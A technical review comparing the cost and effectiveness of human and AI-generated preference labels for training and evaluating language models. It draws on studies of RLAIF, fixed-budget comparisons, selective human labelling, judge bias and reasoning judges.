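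Even $316 is probably too high for the human training labels, because Hakimi and colleagues divided the bill evenly among the 5,000 comments. One person labelled each training comment, while three to six people labelled each of the 1,200 test comments. In the main round, the crowdworkers gave 6,650 verdicts for about $288 including fees, or $0.043 each. At that rate, the human training labels cost about $165, six times as much as the GPT-5.2 set. A single human verdict cost 40 times as much as a model label.

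The table combines these costs with the results of four small classifiers. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for hostile comments and one for all others, and both false alarms and misses lower each score. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Source of training labels | Number of labels | Cost | Macro-F1, average of four classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 3,800 | $165 to $316 | 0.732 |
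| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4 | 0.739 |
| GPT-5.2 | About 25,000 | $28 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5, with reasoning | About 25,000 | $73 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3.5, without reasoning | About 25,000 | $7 | 0.736 |

Classifiers trained on 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels were about as good as those trained on 3,800 crowdworker labels. The larger GPT-5.2 set produced better results than the human set for three of the four classifiers and worse results for the fourth. The test used the crowdworkers' majority verdicts as the correct answers, which probably favoured the human training labels. The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2 labels made between 11 and 30 per cent of their errors with a confidence above 90 per cent, compared with 2 to 14 per cent for those trained on human labels. A moderation team that reviews only uncertain cases would miss these errors.

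The Qwen3.5 rows compare the price of a label with and without reasoning. Hakimi and colleagues ran this open-weight model on their own chips and calculated the cost at $2.79 per GPU-hour. Labelling the comments took 26 GPU-hours with reasoning and 2.5 without, so reasoning raised the price of a label from about $0.0003 to $0.003. A single human verdict cost 15 times as much as a label made with reasoning. Reasoning raised agreement with the human test labels only from 78.9 to 80.3 per cent, and the trained classifiers were no better on average. For 136 comments, the model used up its limit of 16,384 tokens without giving a valid answer.

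### Rubrics for image captions

The ratio can reach several hundred when the human alternative is a piece of writing. *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to describe images in detail. Five larger models first described each image. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared their descriptions with one from the model in training and wrote yes-or-no criteria covering what that model had missed or got wrong. During reinforcement learning, a judge model with 7 billion parameters checked each new caption against these criteria, and the reward was the weighted share it met.

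For 50,000 images, captions from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $517 and the rubrics cost $111, a total of $628, or $0.013 per image. Huang and colleagues put commercial human annotation at $5 to $10 per image, 400 to 800 times as much. However, the human price is for a finished caption, while the main product of the $0.013 is a rubric for scoring captions that the model will write later.

The $628 also excludes the cost of running three of the five captioning models, which have open weights, and the judge, which ran locally. The judge probably cost little. Training used about 49,500 images with four rollouts each, which gave 198,000 captions to check. If each check took one call of 1,500 tokens, judging would cost about $10 to $78 at the rental price and utilisation rates used above for Constitutional AI. If ten criteria were checked in separate calls of the same length, it would cost ten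 times as much.

Most of the $628 went on captions from the larger models, which seem to have helped. A trained 3-billion-parameter model beat its untrained version in 58 per cent of comparisons when one such model wrote captions, and in 68 per cent when five did. The largest trained model, with 7 billion parameters, beat captions written by people in 67 per cent of comparisons, but its untrained version already won 54 per cent. GPT-4.1 judged all these comparisons, so they show a model's preferences more directly than people's.

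### Why the ratios differ so much

The time spent on each label accounts for a large part of the human price. The crowdworkers in the hate-speech study took about 10 seconds per comment, Dubois and colleagues' figures imply 51 seconds per pair, and Saito and colleagues assumed three minutes. Even at equal wages, the price per label would vary about 18-fold across these estimates.

Wages vary even more. The hate-speech study paid £9 an hour, about $12. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on testing model judges with fewer human labels, cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. A three-minute comparison at that rate costs $25, and some medical tasks take hours. List prices such as Google's also include the vendor's overheads and profit, which estimates based only on wages omit.

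Developers may also pay for labels they can't use. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), people and language models decided whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, to one specific person or to nobody in particular. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples but $93.33 per 100 usable ones, so fewer than half of the labels were usable. Counting only usable labels would more than double the ratio of human to model cost.

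Human prices in these studies are roughly proportional to the length of the text, at $0.0022 per word for Lee and colleagues' summaries and $0.0027 for the TikTok comments. A model's price also rises with length, but it includes the instructions, which the model has to process every time. GPT-5.2 processed 312 tokens on average to label a comment of about 16 words. Short items therefore tend to lower the ratio of human to model price, unless the developer puts several in one prompt or caches the instructions.

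The choice of model judge can change the cost ratio between human and model labels more than tenfold. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares several judges on the same nine panels of rubric judgements. Jev Choice, a specialised decision model, cost $0.063 in total. Among the language models, Luna cost 29 times as much as Jev Choice, DeepSeek 66 times and Gemini 325 times. Gemini therefore cost about 11 times as much as Luna.

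Discounts and repeated calls also change the ratio. Without the half-price batch rate, the ratio in the hate-speech study would fall from 77 to 39. If GPT-5.2 had also judged each item twice, as judges of answer pairs usually do, the ratio would fall to about 19. Because these factors multiply, ratios of 12 and 700 can both be correct in different settings.

### Costs that the estimates omit

A price per label usually excludes the cost of generating the answers, which is the same whether people or models label them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which tests ways to choose the answers most worth labelling, used about as much compute to generate the candidate answers as to judge them all. If generation costs as much as the model's labels, including it on both sides reduces a human-to-model price ratio of 77 to 39, because (77 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 39.

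The hate-speech study's 1,200 test comments add about $250 in labelling costs, by the same count that gives $165 for the human training labels. That is nine times the cost of all the GPT-5.2 labels. A developer who needs the test set either way would pay $416 with human training labels and about $280 with GPT-5.2 labels, a saving of a third. The $416 excludes an earlier pilot, in which ten people answered a single question about each comment and agreed so poorly that the researchers split the question in two.

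### Equal numbers of labels can have different value

Li and colleagues had people check a sample of GPT-3.5's labels. The basic method picked the right answer for 78 per cent of open questions, 56 per cent of mathematics problems and 48 per cent of multiple-choice questions, where it did no better than chance. Overall, it was right 58.6 per cent of the time. Checking against reference answers raised overall accuracy to 68.4 per cent and added only 9 per cent to the price.

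A simple model shows how much that is worth. If a judge is right with probability p and its mistakes are random, the number of labels needed to recover a preference grows in proportion to

1 / (2p − 1)².

A developer needs about 34 times as many labels at 58.6 per cent accuracy as with a perfect judge, and about 7 times as many at 68.4 per cent. Each of the more accurate labels is therefore worth more than four times as much. Compared with flawless human labels at ¥150 per prompt, the basic method's cost advantage falls from about 470-fold to 14-fold, and the improved method's from about 430-fold to 58-fold. The true advantage is larger because real human labels also contain mistakes, and people can even be less accurate than a model. On the 174 uses of "they" that Hartmann tested, the best model was right 94.5 per cent of the time and the human majority vote 86.2 per cent.

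The formula also assumes that mistakes are random, but a judge's mistakes often follow a pattern. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have more noise and model labels have more bias. Collecting more labels from the same judge tends to average out noise but not bias. In the hate-speech study, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 flagged comments about border control as hostile more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points depending on the model and prompt. Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people much less often when people had chosen the shorter answer.

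The table below lists the estimates with the units and prices used in each. Ratios come from unrounded prices where these are available.

| Year | Source and task | Judge | Unit | Human price | Model price | Ratio | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Lee and colleagues, summaries | GPT-4 prices for PaLM 2 labels | Pair, both orders | $0.67 | $0.06 | 12 | Judge's second reading, annotator training, setup |
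| 2023 | Saito and colleagues, chatbot answers | GPT-4 | Evaluation | $0.75 | $0.05 | 15 | Recruitment, fees |
| 2023 | Dubois and colleagues, answers to instructions | 13 simulated annotators | Pair | $0.30 | $0.006 | 50 | Designing and testing the simulation |
| 2024 | Li and colleagues, mixed prompts | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Prompt with 36 pairs | ¥150 or ¥227 | ¥0.32 to ¥0.35 | 430 to 710 | Generating answers, writing reference answers |
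| 2025 | *ConvCodeWorld*, written feedback on code | GPT-4o | Turn | $0.93 | $0.014 | 69 | Recruitment, fees, quality checks |
| 2025 | Lambert, preference data in general | GPT-4o | Label | $1 to over $10 | Under $0.01 | Over 100 to over 1,000 | Answer generation, testing |
| 2026 | Hakimi and colleagues, hate speech | GPT-5.2, batch rate | Comment | $0.083 | $0.0011 | 77 | Pilot study, filtering comments by topic |
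| 2026 | Hakimi and colleagues, hate speech | Qwen3.5 with reasoning | Comment | $0.083 | $0.0028 | 30 | Pilot study, filtering comments by topic |
| 2026 | Huang and colleagues, image captions | Rubrics by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Image | $5 to $10 | $0.013 | 400 to 800 | Open-weight captioning models, local judge |

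## Training experiments with human and model labels

The most direct way to test model labels is to train two policies that differ only in whether humans or a model labelled the data, then have people compare the policies' answers. Lee and colleagues, whose $0.67 price estimate appears above, did this on three tasks.

### The same answer pairs with different labels

Lee and colleagues compared human and model labels on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a conversation and giving harmless ones. Public datasets already contained human labels for pairs of answers. They had PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs, then trained one reward model on each set of labels. Each reward model scored the outputs of its own policy during reinforcement learning. The reward models and policies all started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller model. The baseline was the small model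 before reinforcement learning, when it had only been trained to imitate example answers.

Raters then ranked the different policies' answers. They saw about 2,000 prompts across all the tests, with three raters per prompt. For harmlessness, they marked answers as harmful or harmless instead of ranking them, because many were equally safe.

| Comparison | Result | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
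| Summarisation: AI labels preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summarisation: human labels preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summarisation: AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels preferred to baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: human labels preferred to baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels preferred to human labels | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless answers, baseline | 64% | 64% |
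| Harmless answers, human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers, AI labels | 88% | 91% |

The researchers adjusted for length because reinforcement learning lengthened the summaries from an average of 132 characters to just over 160, and raters tend to like longer answers. They fitted a model that predicts a rater's choice from the ratio of the two answers' lengths, then used its prediction for answers of equal length. The adjustment removes more than half of the improvement in summarisation for both human and model labels.

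Human and AI labels did about equally well on summarisation and helpfulness. If each task had a third of the prompts, the margin of error on a 50 per cent result would be about four points, so the experiment rules out a large difference but not a small one. The AI labels did clearly better on harmlessness, but that measure ignores usefulness, so a policy that refused every request would score 100 per cent.

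Reward models trained on human labels picked the answer that people had preferred in 79.3 per cent of held-out summary pairs, compared with 74.2 per cent for those trained on AI labels. The figures were 76.0 and 67.8 per cent for helpfulness, and 72.1 and 69.7 per cent for harmlessness. Some gap is expected because the held-out labels came from the same people as the human training labels. A developer who chose between label sources by reward-model accuracy alone could also choose the wrong one, because accuracy on this test did not predict which AI labels would train the better policy. A simple judge prompt produced a more accurate summarisation reward model than a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning (77.9 against 74.2 per cent), yet raters preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59 per cent of the time, or 55 per cent after adjusting for length.

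Lee and colleagues also tried in-loop judging, with the Extra-Small model scoring every rollout directly. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline 74 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent when the same model instead labelled a dataset for a reward model. In a direct comparison, raters preferred the in-loop policy 60 per cent of the time (56 per cent adjusted). In-loop judging takes about five times as many calls here, but with a small enough judge it can still need less compute than one-off labelling by a large judge.

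Combining human and AI labels didn't help. A policy trained with a reward model that used both beat the baseline 71 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for human labels alone. The difference was not significant.

### The same budget

In these comparisons, both policies had the same number of labels, but a developer with a fixed budget could buy far more labels from a model than from people. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared the two at equal spending.

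The experiments trained three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on helpfulness and summarisation. The human data came from existing datasets. For the synthetic data, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote a conversation or a Reddit post under a random persona, then produced two candidate answers or summaries. Qwen-3-32B compared each pair 32 times in random order, and the majority choice became the label.

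Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers. It then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same probability formula as a reward model, but defines an answer's score as

score = β × log(policy's probability of the answer / starting model's probability of the answer).

Training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and β controls how far the policy may move from its starting point.

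Banerjee and colleagues estimated the cost of a human example at $1.30, based on an earlier project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. That project spent at least $60,000 on labour for 39,000 to 45,000 examples. The estimate does not reflect what was paid for the datasets in the experiment. At one provider's July 2026 prices, a synthetic example cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation. By this estimate, a human example cost 127 times as much as a synthetic one for helpfulness and 67 times as much for summarisation.

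The judge's 32 votes accounted for about 99 per cent of the synthetic cost, and most of them were probably unnecessary. A single vote matched the majority 92 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 88 per cent for summarisation. With two votes per pair, a helpfulness example would cost about $0.0008, a thirteenth of the price with 32, although the labels would be somewhat noisier.

The budgets ran from $100 to $1,000, with an extra $13,000 tier for human data. For helpfulness, $100 buys 76 human examples or about 9,800 synthetic ones, and $13,000 buys 10,000 human examples. The open-weight OpenAI model gpt-oss-20b judged quality by comparing each trained model's answer with the human-preferred answer to the same prompt, on 2,048 prompts per task. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

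Training on synthetic data produced most of its gain in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars. After that, the win rate levelled off for Llama and Qwen. For Olmo it dropped from 88 to 79 per cent at $1,000, while the share of answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent. The best human source was HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared assistants' answers under written guidelines. Models trained on $1,000 of it stayed close to the untrained baseline. With $13,000 of it, Llama and Qwen beat their best synthetic results, but Olmo did not.

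The paper describes the budget at which human data catches up with synthetic data as roughly two orders of magnitude larger, which is probably too high. The $13,000 tier is 33 to 65 times the $200 to $400 at which synthetic data already did well, and the researchers tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data could catch up anywhere in that range.

On summarisation, human data never caught up. Llama's best win rate was 72 per cent with synthetic data and 59 per cent with human data. Qwen could already summarise before training, and small amounts of human data made it worse:

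| Human examples | Cost at $1.30 each | Qwen's win rate on summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Even the last of these figures is below what a few hundred dollars of synthetic data achieved.

Price explains only part of this difference. About $200 buys 10,300 synthetic summarisation examples, close to the number of human examples in the $13,000 tier, and most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first $100. The synthetic summaries were therefore better training data even at similar numbers. On helpfulness, however, Llama and Qwen performed better when trained on 10,000 human examples than on any quantity of synthetic data up to about 98,000 examples.

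The experiment compares datasets that differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels. Lee and colleagues used human labels from the same summarisation dataset and found no gap between human and model labels, but their judge labelled the same summaries as the humans, and they used 92,000 pairs and asked people to rate the results. Banerjee and colleagues used at most 12,000 examples and had a language model rate the results. In a check on 50 comparisons per task, that model agreed with two of the researchers about as often as the two agreed with each other, though agreement rates from samples this small can be off by more than ten percentage points.

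The rating instructions may also have widened the summarisation gap. They required a summary to be brief and cleanly formatted before the model considered its content. Summaries averaged 213 tokens from models trained on human data and 92 from models trained on synthetic data. Some of the human data's losses may therefore reflect length and formatting more than how well the summaries captured the post.

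Banerjee and colleagues redrew the curves with human labels priced from $1.00 to $1.60, and all the conclusions held. But published estimates of a human label's price vary much more, from $0.30 or less to over $10. This doesn't affect the summarisation result, because human data stayed behind synthetic data at every quantity tested. For helpfulness, human data caught up somewhere between 769 and 10,000 examples, which would cost $230 to $3,000 at $0.30 each, or $7,700 to $100,000 at $10 each. If crowdworkers are cheap enough, human data might become competitive at budgets not far above those where synthetic data levels off.

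The source of the human data also mattered. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset infers preferences from Reddit scores, counting a comment as better if it outscored an earlier one on the same post. Models trained on it did worse than the untrained baseline in all three families, even after the researchers restricted the data to four question-and-answer forums and kept only pairs with a large difference in score. They blame the preference signal. However, Lee and colleagues had also tried this dataset and found no meaningful improvement from either human or AI labels after correcting for length. The comments themselves may therefore be poor training material, regardless of who or what labels them.

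Splitting the budget did no better than Lee and colleagues' combination of labels. Banerjee and colleagues spent 95 to 99 per cent of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. Synthetic examples are so cheap that even the 99 per cent split contained more synthetic than human helpfulness examples. On average, almost no mixture beat the better of the two pure sources. For Llama on summarisation, the mixtures scored 52 to 56 per cent, below both the pure synthetic and pure human results.

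### Writing answers instead of judging them

Every model in the fixed-budget study learned to imitate the preferred answers before it learned from comparisons. Some of the synthetic data's success may therefore come from the answers the Llama model wrote, even though nearly all the money went on having Qwen judge them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue more generally, in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, that a strong model's compute may be better used to write demonstrations (example answers for the policy to imitate) than to produce labels.

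Open-source developers often trained a model on demonstrations from GPT-3.5 and then on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. When the second stage improved the model, they credited the feedback. This practice raised the suspicion that the model might simply have benefited from its first training on data from GPT-4.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers took about 46,000 prompts and trained several base models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, in four ways:

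- imitating GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts
- imitating GPT-3.5 on a tenth of the prompts, then DPO with GPT-4's labels on the rest
- imitating GPT-4's answers to all the prompts
- imitating GPT-4 on a tenth of the prompts, then DPO with GPT-4's labels on the rest

GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Adding GPT-4's labels to GPT-3.5's demonstrations often raised the win rate by more than ten points. But training on GPT-4's demonstrations alone did as well or better for every base model, and adding GPT-4's labels to those demonstrations helped little or not at all. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4. The setup should have favoured feedback, since the model that supplied the labels also judged the results, using the same prompt.

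Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a simulation of 100 possible answers ranked by quality. A strong model's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and a weak model's around the 40th. Comparing pairs of the weak model's own answers teaches it to favour the better ones, but the pairs hardly ever include anything near the 80th percentile, so it has little chance to learn such answers. Imitating the strong model teaches it such answers directly. The result could reverse if the weak model sometimes wrote answers above the 80th percentile, because feedback could reinforce them and make it better than the strong model.

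A demonstration may also be cheaper than a comparison, depending on how the judge works. If a prompt has 200 tokens, each answer 300 and the judge's instructions another 200, comparing two answers in both orders processes 2,000 tokens. Writing a demonstration processes 500 and takes about a quarter of the operations. The dollar costs are much closer because output tokens are priced higher than input tokens. At the frontier prices used earlier ($8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens), the demonstration costs $0.014, compared with $0.008 for a one-token verdict in one order and $0.016 in both. A judge that reasons at length costs many times more than the demonstration.

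This argument applies only when a developer has a model worth imitating, and a developer at the frontier may not have one. In Lee and colleagues' in-loop experiment on helpfulness, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, so there was no stronger model to copy, yet raters preferred the trained policy to the baseline 66 per cent of the time. Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying their result to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write excellent ones, so human comparisons can teach a model things that human demonstrations can't.

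Practice since then partly supports them. Lambert writes that model-written demonstrations have largely replaced human ones, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. For preference data, he reports that AI labels perform comparably to human ones in academic studies, but frontier developers still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

He also describes a method that uses the strong model in another way. In on-policy distillation, the policy writes an answer and the strong model reads it, and the reward for each token is

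log(strong model's probability of the token) − log(policy's probability of the token).

The policy thus gets feedback on its own mistakes, which it wouldn't encounter by imitating someone else's finished answers. The strong model doesn't generate any text, so it uses about as much compute per answer as a judge giving a one-token verdict. But the developer needs access to the strong model's token probabilities, and the two models usually have to split text into tokens the same way. Lambert names Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained with newer forms of distillation.

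### Why more labels remove noise but not bias

Lambert's rule of thumb, that human labels have more noise (random mistakes) and AI labels more bias (mistakes that lean one way), matters more as a dataset grows. If a developer uses n independent labels to estimate how often people prefer one kind of answer, the expected squared error is

bias² + variance / n.

More labels shrink the second term and leave the first unchanged.

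Suppose that on some type of question people prefer the shorter answer in 60 per cent of pairs. Hurried crowdworkers choose the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time at random, so 54 per cent of their labels favour the shorter answer (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). A model judge makes no random mistakes but is biased towards longer answers, and favours the shorter answer in only 45 per cent of pairs. With 100 labels, the margin of error is about ten points, and neither source gives a clear result. With 10,000 labels, the margin is about one point. The human labels then clearly favour shorter answers, which is correct, although they understate the preference. The judge's labels clearly favour longer answers, and a policy trained on them will learn to write longer answers. Buying another 10,000 labels from the judge would reduce the margin of error but not the bias, so the developer would become more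 confident in the wrong result.

This could help explain why, in the fixed-budget study, results level off so early with synthetic data but keep improving with human data. Banerjee and colleagues offer a related explanation, that a single generator and a single judge supply less and less new information.

The rule is only approximate. Human labels can be noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noise makes up 39 per cent of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset and 48 per cent of those in the Reddit-score dataset, but under 4 per cent in HelpSteer. If 39 per cent of Anthropic's labels were wrong at random, however, no reward model could match more than about 61 per cent of held-out labels, yet Lee and colleagues' reward models matched 72 and 76 per cent on two parts of the same dataset. Either the estimate is too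 high or many of the mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn, which makes them closer to bias. People also share some tastes that a developer may not want, such as the liking for longer answers that Lee and colleagues had to correct for.

Correcting a judge's bias is difficult because something that looks like a bias may be a sign of quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests a correction for length, which helped on a benchmark where length was misleading but did harm on a set of summaries where people gave the longer ones higher scores. A developer needs some reliable labels to tell which case applies, and for matters of human taste these have to come from people.

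### Sending people the cases that models get wrong

A small number of human labels may be more useful if the developer carefully chooses which pairs people label. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) use a reward model to choose them. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the researchers train the reward model on those labels. They then rank the pairs by the reward model's score for the labelled winner minus its score for the labelled loser. A large positive difference means that the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. A difference near or below zero means that the reward model scores the loser about as high as the winner, or higher, despite having been trained on that label. This often happens because GPT-4o mislabelled the pair.

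The method keeps the labels with large positive differences, automatically reverses those with the most negative differences, and sends the pairs with the next-lowest differences to people. A new reward model then trains on the confident labels and the human ones, with each human label repeated four times so that the more numerous AI labels don't outweigh them. The cycle repeats several times on a quarter of the dataset, and the last reward model then labels the full dataset.

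The reward model's accuracy reached 89.6 per cent with human labels for 6 per cent of the pairs in Anthropic's dataset, compared with 74.7 per cent for GPT-4o's own labels. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7 per cent of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent. Most of the gain came from the choice of pairs. The method gained 16 times as much accuracy per human label as random selection on the Anthropic data, and 5 times as much on the summaries. Repeating the cycle with no human labels left accuracy at about 75 per cent.

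Xu and colleagues then used each set of labels to train a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared its answers with those of the same model before DPO:

| Labels | Win rate, Anthropic conversations | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for chosen pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
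| Human labels, corrected by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |

Xu and colleagues simulated the human annotators in this experiment with existing labels instead of hiring people to label the chosen pairs. They first trained a reward model on the full human dataset and reversed every label that it disagreed with, which was 25 per cent of the Anthropic labels and 20 per cent of the summary labels. They did this because errors in the original labels would otherwise have been concentrated among the pairs that the method selects. But the corrected labels always agree with a reward model, so another reward model can probably learn from them more easily than from real people's labels. The shares of 6 and 7 per cent therefore apply to unusually consistent annotators, and real ones might need to label more. The correction also required a complete set of human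 labels, which a developer using the method would be trying to avoid buying.

If those shares hold, the cost of labelling the Anthropic data would fall from $108,000 for all 161,000 pairs to $6,500 for 6 per cent of them (about 9,700 labels at $0.67 each). The true saving would be smaller. The chosen pairs are the hard ones, so they may take longer to judge and need more annotators. At the default setting, people also label only 1 per cent of the dataset in each round, so 6 per cent takes six rounds, with a new reward model to train between rounds. Xu and colleagues suggest using a few larger batches instead.

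Still, their results fit the failure of simple mixtures in the other two studies. Human labels added at random mostly duplicate labels the judge already gets right.

### How far a judge can reduce the human labels in an evaluation

Testing the finished model also requires human labels. A model judge can score many more answers than people can, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that there is a limit to how many human labels using one can save.

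Some tests mark each answer as good or bad, for example by whether it is correct, safe or better than another model's answer, and estimate a model's share of good answers. A judge that agrees with people 85 per cent of the time can get this share wrong by 15 points if all its disagreements go in one direction. That direction can differ between models, so the judge is only certain to rank two models correctly if their true shares differ by more than 30 points.

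A weak judge especially underrates strong models, because it marks their correct answers wrong on questions where it is mistaken. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's answers as the key to a multiple-choice test, then scored Claude Sonnet and hypothetical versions of it that made fewer mistakes. The more accurate versions tended to score lower.

The remedy is to have people label a small random sample and use it to correct the judge:

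estimate = judge's average score on the large sample + average of (human score − judge's score) on the small sample.

The second part measures and removes the judge's bias, so the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate in a different way. It notes that most evaluations still either trust the judge or correct it by rules of thumb.

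The correction is only as precise as the small human sample allows. If the judge's scores cost nothing and the developer weights them in the best possible way, each human label does the work of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. A correlation of 0.5 makes 1,000 human labels as good as 1,333. A correlation of 0.9 makes them as good as about 5,300.

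The theorem states that when the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, ρ² can't exceed one half. Each human label is then worth at most two labels collected without a judge, however many answers the judge scores. For example, suppose a model answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and the judge is also right 90 per cent of the time. In the best case, the judge catches all of the model's errors, which are 10 per cent of its answers, and the judge's own errors, another 10 per cent, all fall on correct answers. Half of the answers it marks as wrong are therefore right, so its scores predict the human ones poorly. Here ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 without a judge. If experts charge $20 per answer, a test that would have cost $20,000 costs about $11,100.

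The limit on savings doesn't apply when the judge is clearly better than the model it evaluates. A developer who uses a frontier model to test a small one may save much more, but a developer testing a new frontier model probably can't. In experiments on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues saw savings of more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

The 6 and 7 per cent in Xu and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this. The theorem concerns a fair estimate of a model's average score from a random sample of human labels, whereas Xu and colleagues chose their pairs and used them for training. But a developer who saves 94 per cent of the human labels in training may still have to pay for at least half of the human labels that testing would otherwise need. Replacing experts with crowdworkers doesn't avoid this limit, because the theorem applies to any cheap substitute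 for the true score, including a human one.

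## Experiments on larger judges and longer reasoning

A developer who wants a more accurate judge can use a larger model, have the same model reason for longer, or collect several verdicts on each pair. Each option raises the price of a label, and the accuracy it adds depends heavily on what the judge is comparing.

### Larger judges

Lee and colleagues had three sizes of PaLM 2 label the same pairs of Reddit summaries and measured how often each agreed with the human label. They used only pairs the human annotators had been confident about, so agreement on a full dataset would probably be lower.

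| Judge | Agreement | Chose the same position in both orders | Labels needed, compared with the largest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% | 4.9 times |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% | 1.4 times |
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% | 1 |

The last column uses the earlier formula for random, independent errors, in which the information in each label is proportional to (2a − 1)², where a is the agreement. The result is 0.56² = 0.314 for the largest judge and 0.254² = 0.065 for the smallest, so a developer would need 4.9 times as many labels from the smallest judge to get the same information. The smallest judge would still be cheaper overall if each of its labels cost less than a fifth as much and generating the extra pairs of answers cost nothing. In practice, generating the answers can take as much compute as judging them.

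The smallest judge's errors are far from random, however. When Lee and colleagues reversed the order of the two summaries, it chose the same position in 56 per cent of pairs, nearly always the second, so its verdicts on these pairs had little to do with the summaries. If averaging the two orders makes such labels no better than a coin toss, the judge must have agreed with people on 79 per cent of the other pairs (0.56 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.79 ≈ 0.627). A developer can identify and discard the unreliable pairs by checking both orders. If this were done for both judges, the smallest would need only about 2.6 times as many pairs as the largest.

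The formula also leaves out bias, which collecting more labels doesn't remove. Random mistakes by the human annotators matter less, because they shrink 2a − 1 by the same factor for every judge and so cancel out of the comparison.

### Short explanations and repeated verdicts

Asking PaLM 2 Large to explain its reasoning before choosing raised agreement slightly. The explanations were short, averaging 61 tokens. On summaries, agreement rose from 76.1 to 77.5 per cent with a simple prompt and from 77.4 to 78.0 per cent with a detailed one. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the gain was just over one point with the simple prompt and close to zero with the detailed one.

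Lee and colleagues also sampled 16 explanations instead of one and averaged the resulting probabilities. This took 16 times as many calls, and agreement fell from 78.0 per cent to between 72.8 and 76.2 per cent. To get 16 different explanations, the researchers had to raise the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of each token more random. This probably lowered agreement by making the explanations worse, and averaging did little to offset the effect. Agreement fell further the higher they set the temperature, while using 4 explanations instead of 16 changed the result by at most 0.4 points. Bai and colleagues, however, saw a slight gain from averaging five chains of reasoning.

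### Reasoning models as judges

PaLM 2 wasn't trained to reason at length, so these small gains may be a poor guide to newer judges. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models, whose long reasoning stage can be switched on or off, so the same model can be compared with and without reasoning tokens. The models judged answer pairs from RewardBench, in which one answer is known to be better, and saw each pair in both orders.

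For the model with 4 billion parameters, reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points, from 79.1 per cent, and took 1.82 times as many operations. The table shows the results by type of pair, with estimates from the (2a − 1)² formula of how much more each label is worth.

| Type of pair | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Information per label | Operations per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
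| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 1.04 times | 1.47 times |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 8.1 times | 1.87 times |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 1.2 times | 1.50 times |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1% | 96.1% | 2.9 times | 2.45 times |

On ordinary chat and safety, a developer would do better to skip the reasoning and label more pairs. On hard chat pairs, where the judge is barely better than chance without reasoning, reasoning is well worth its cost. Reasoning also comes out ahead on mathematics and code, by a smaller margin that widens when the cost of generating extra answers is included. All four estimates are weakened by the formula's assumption that errors are random.

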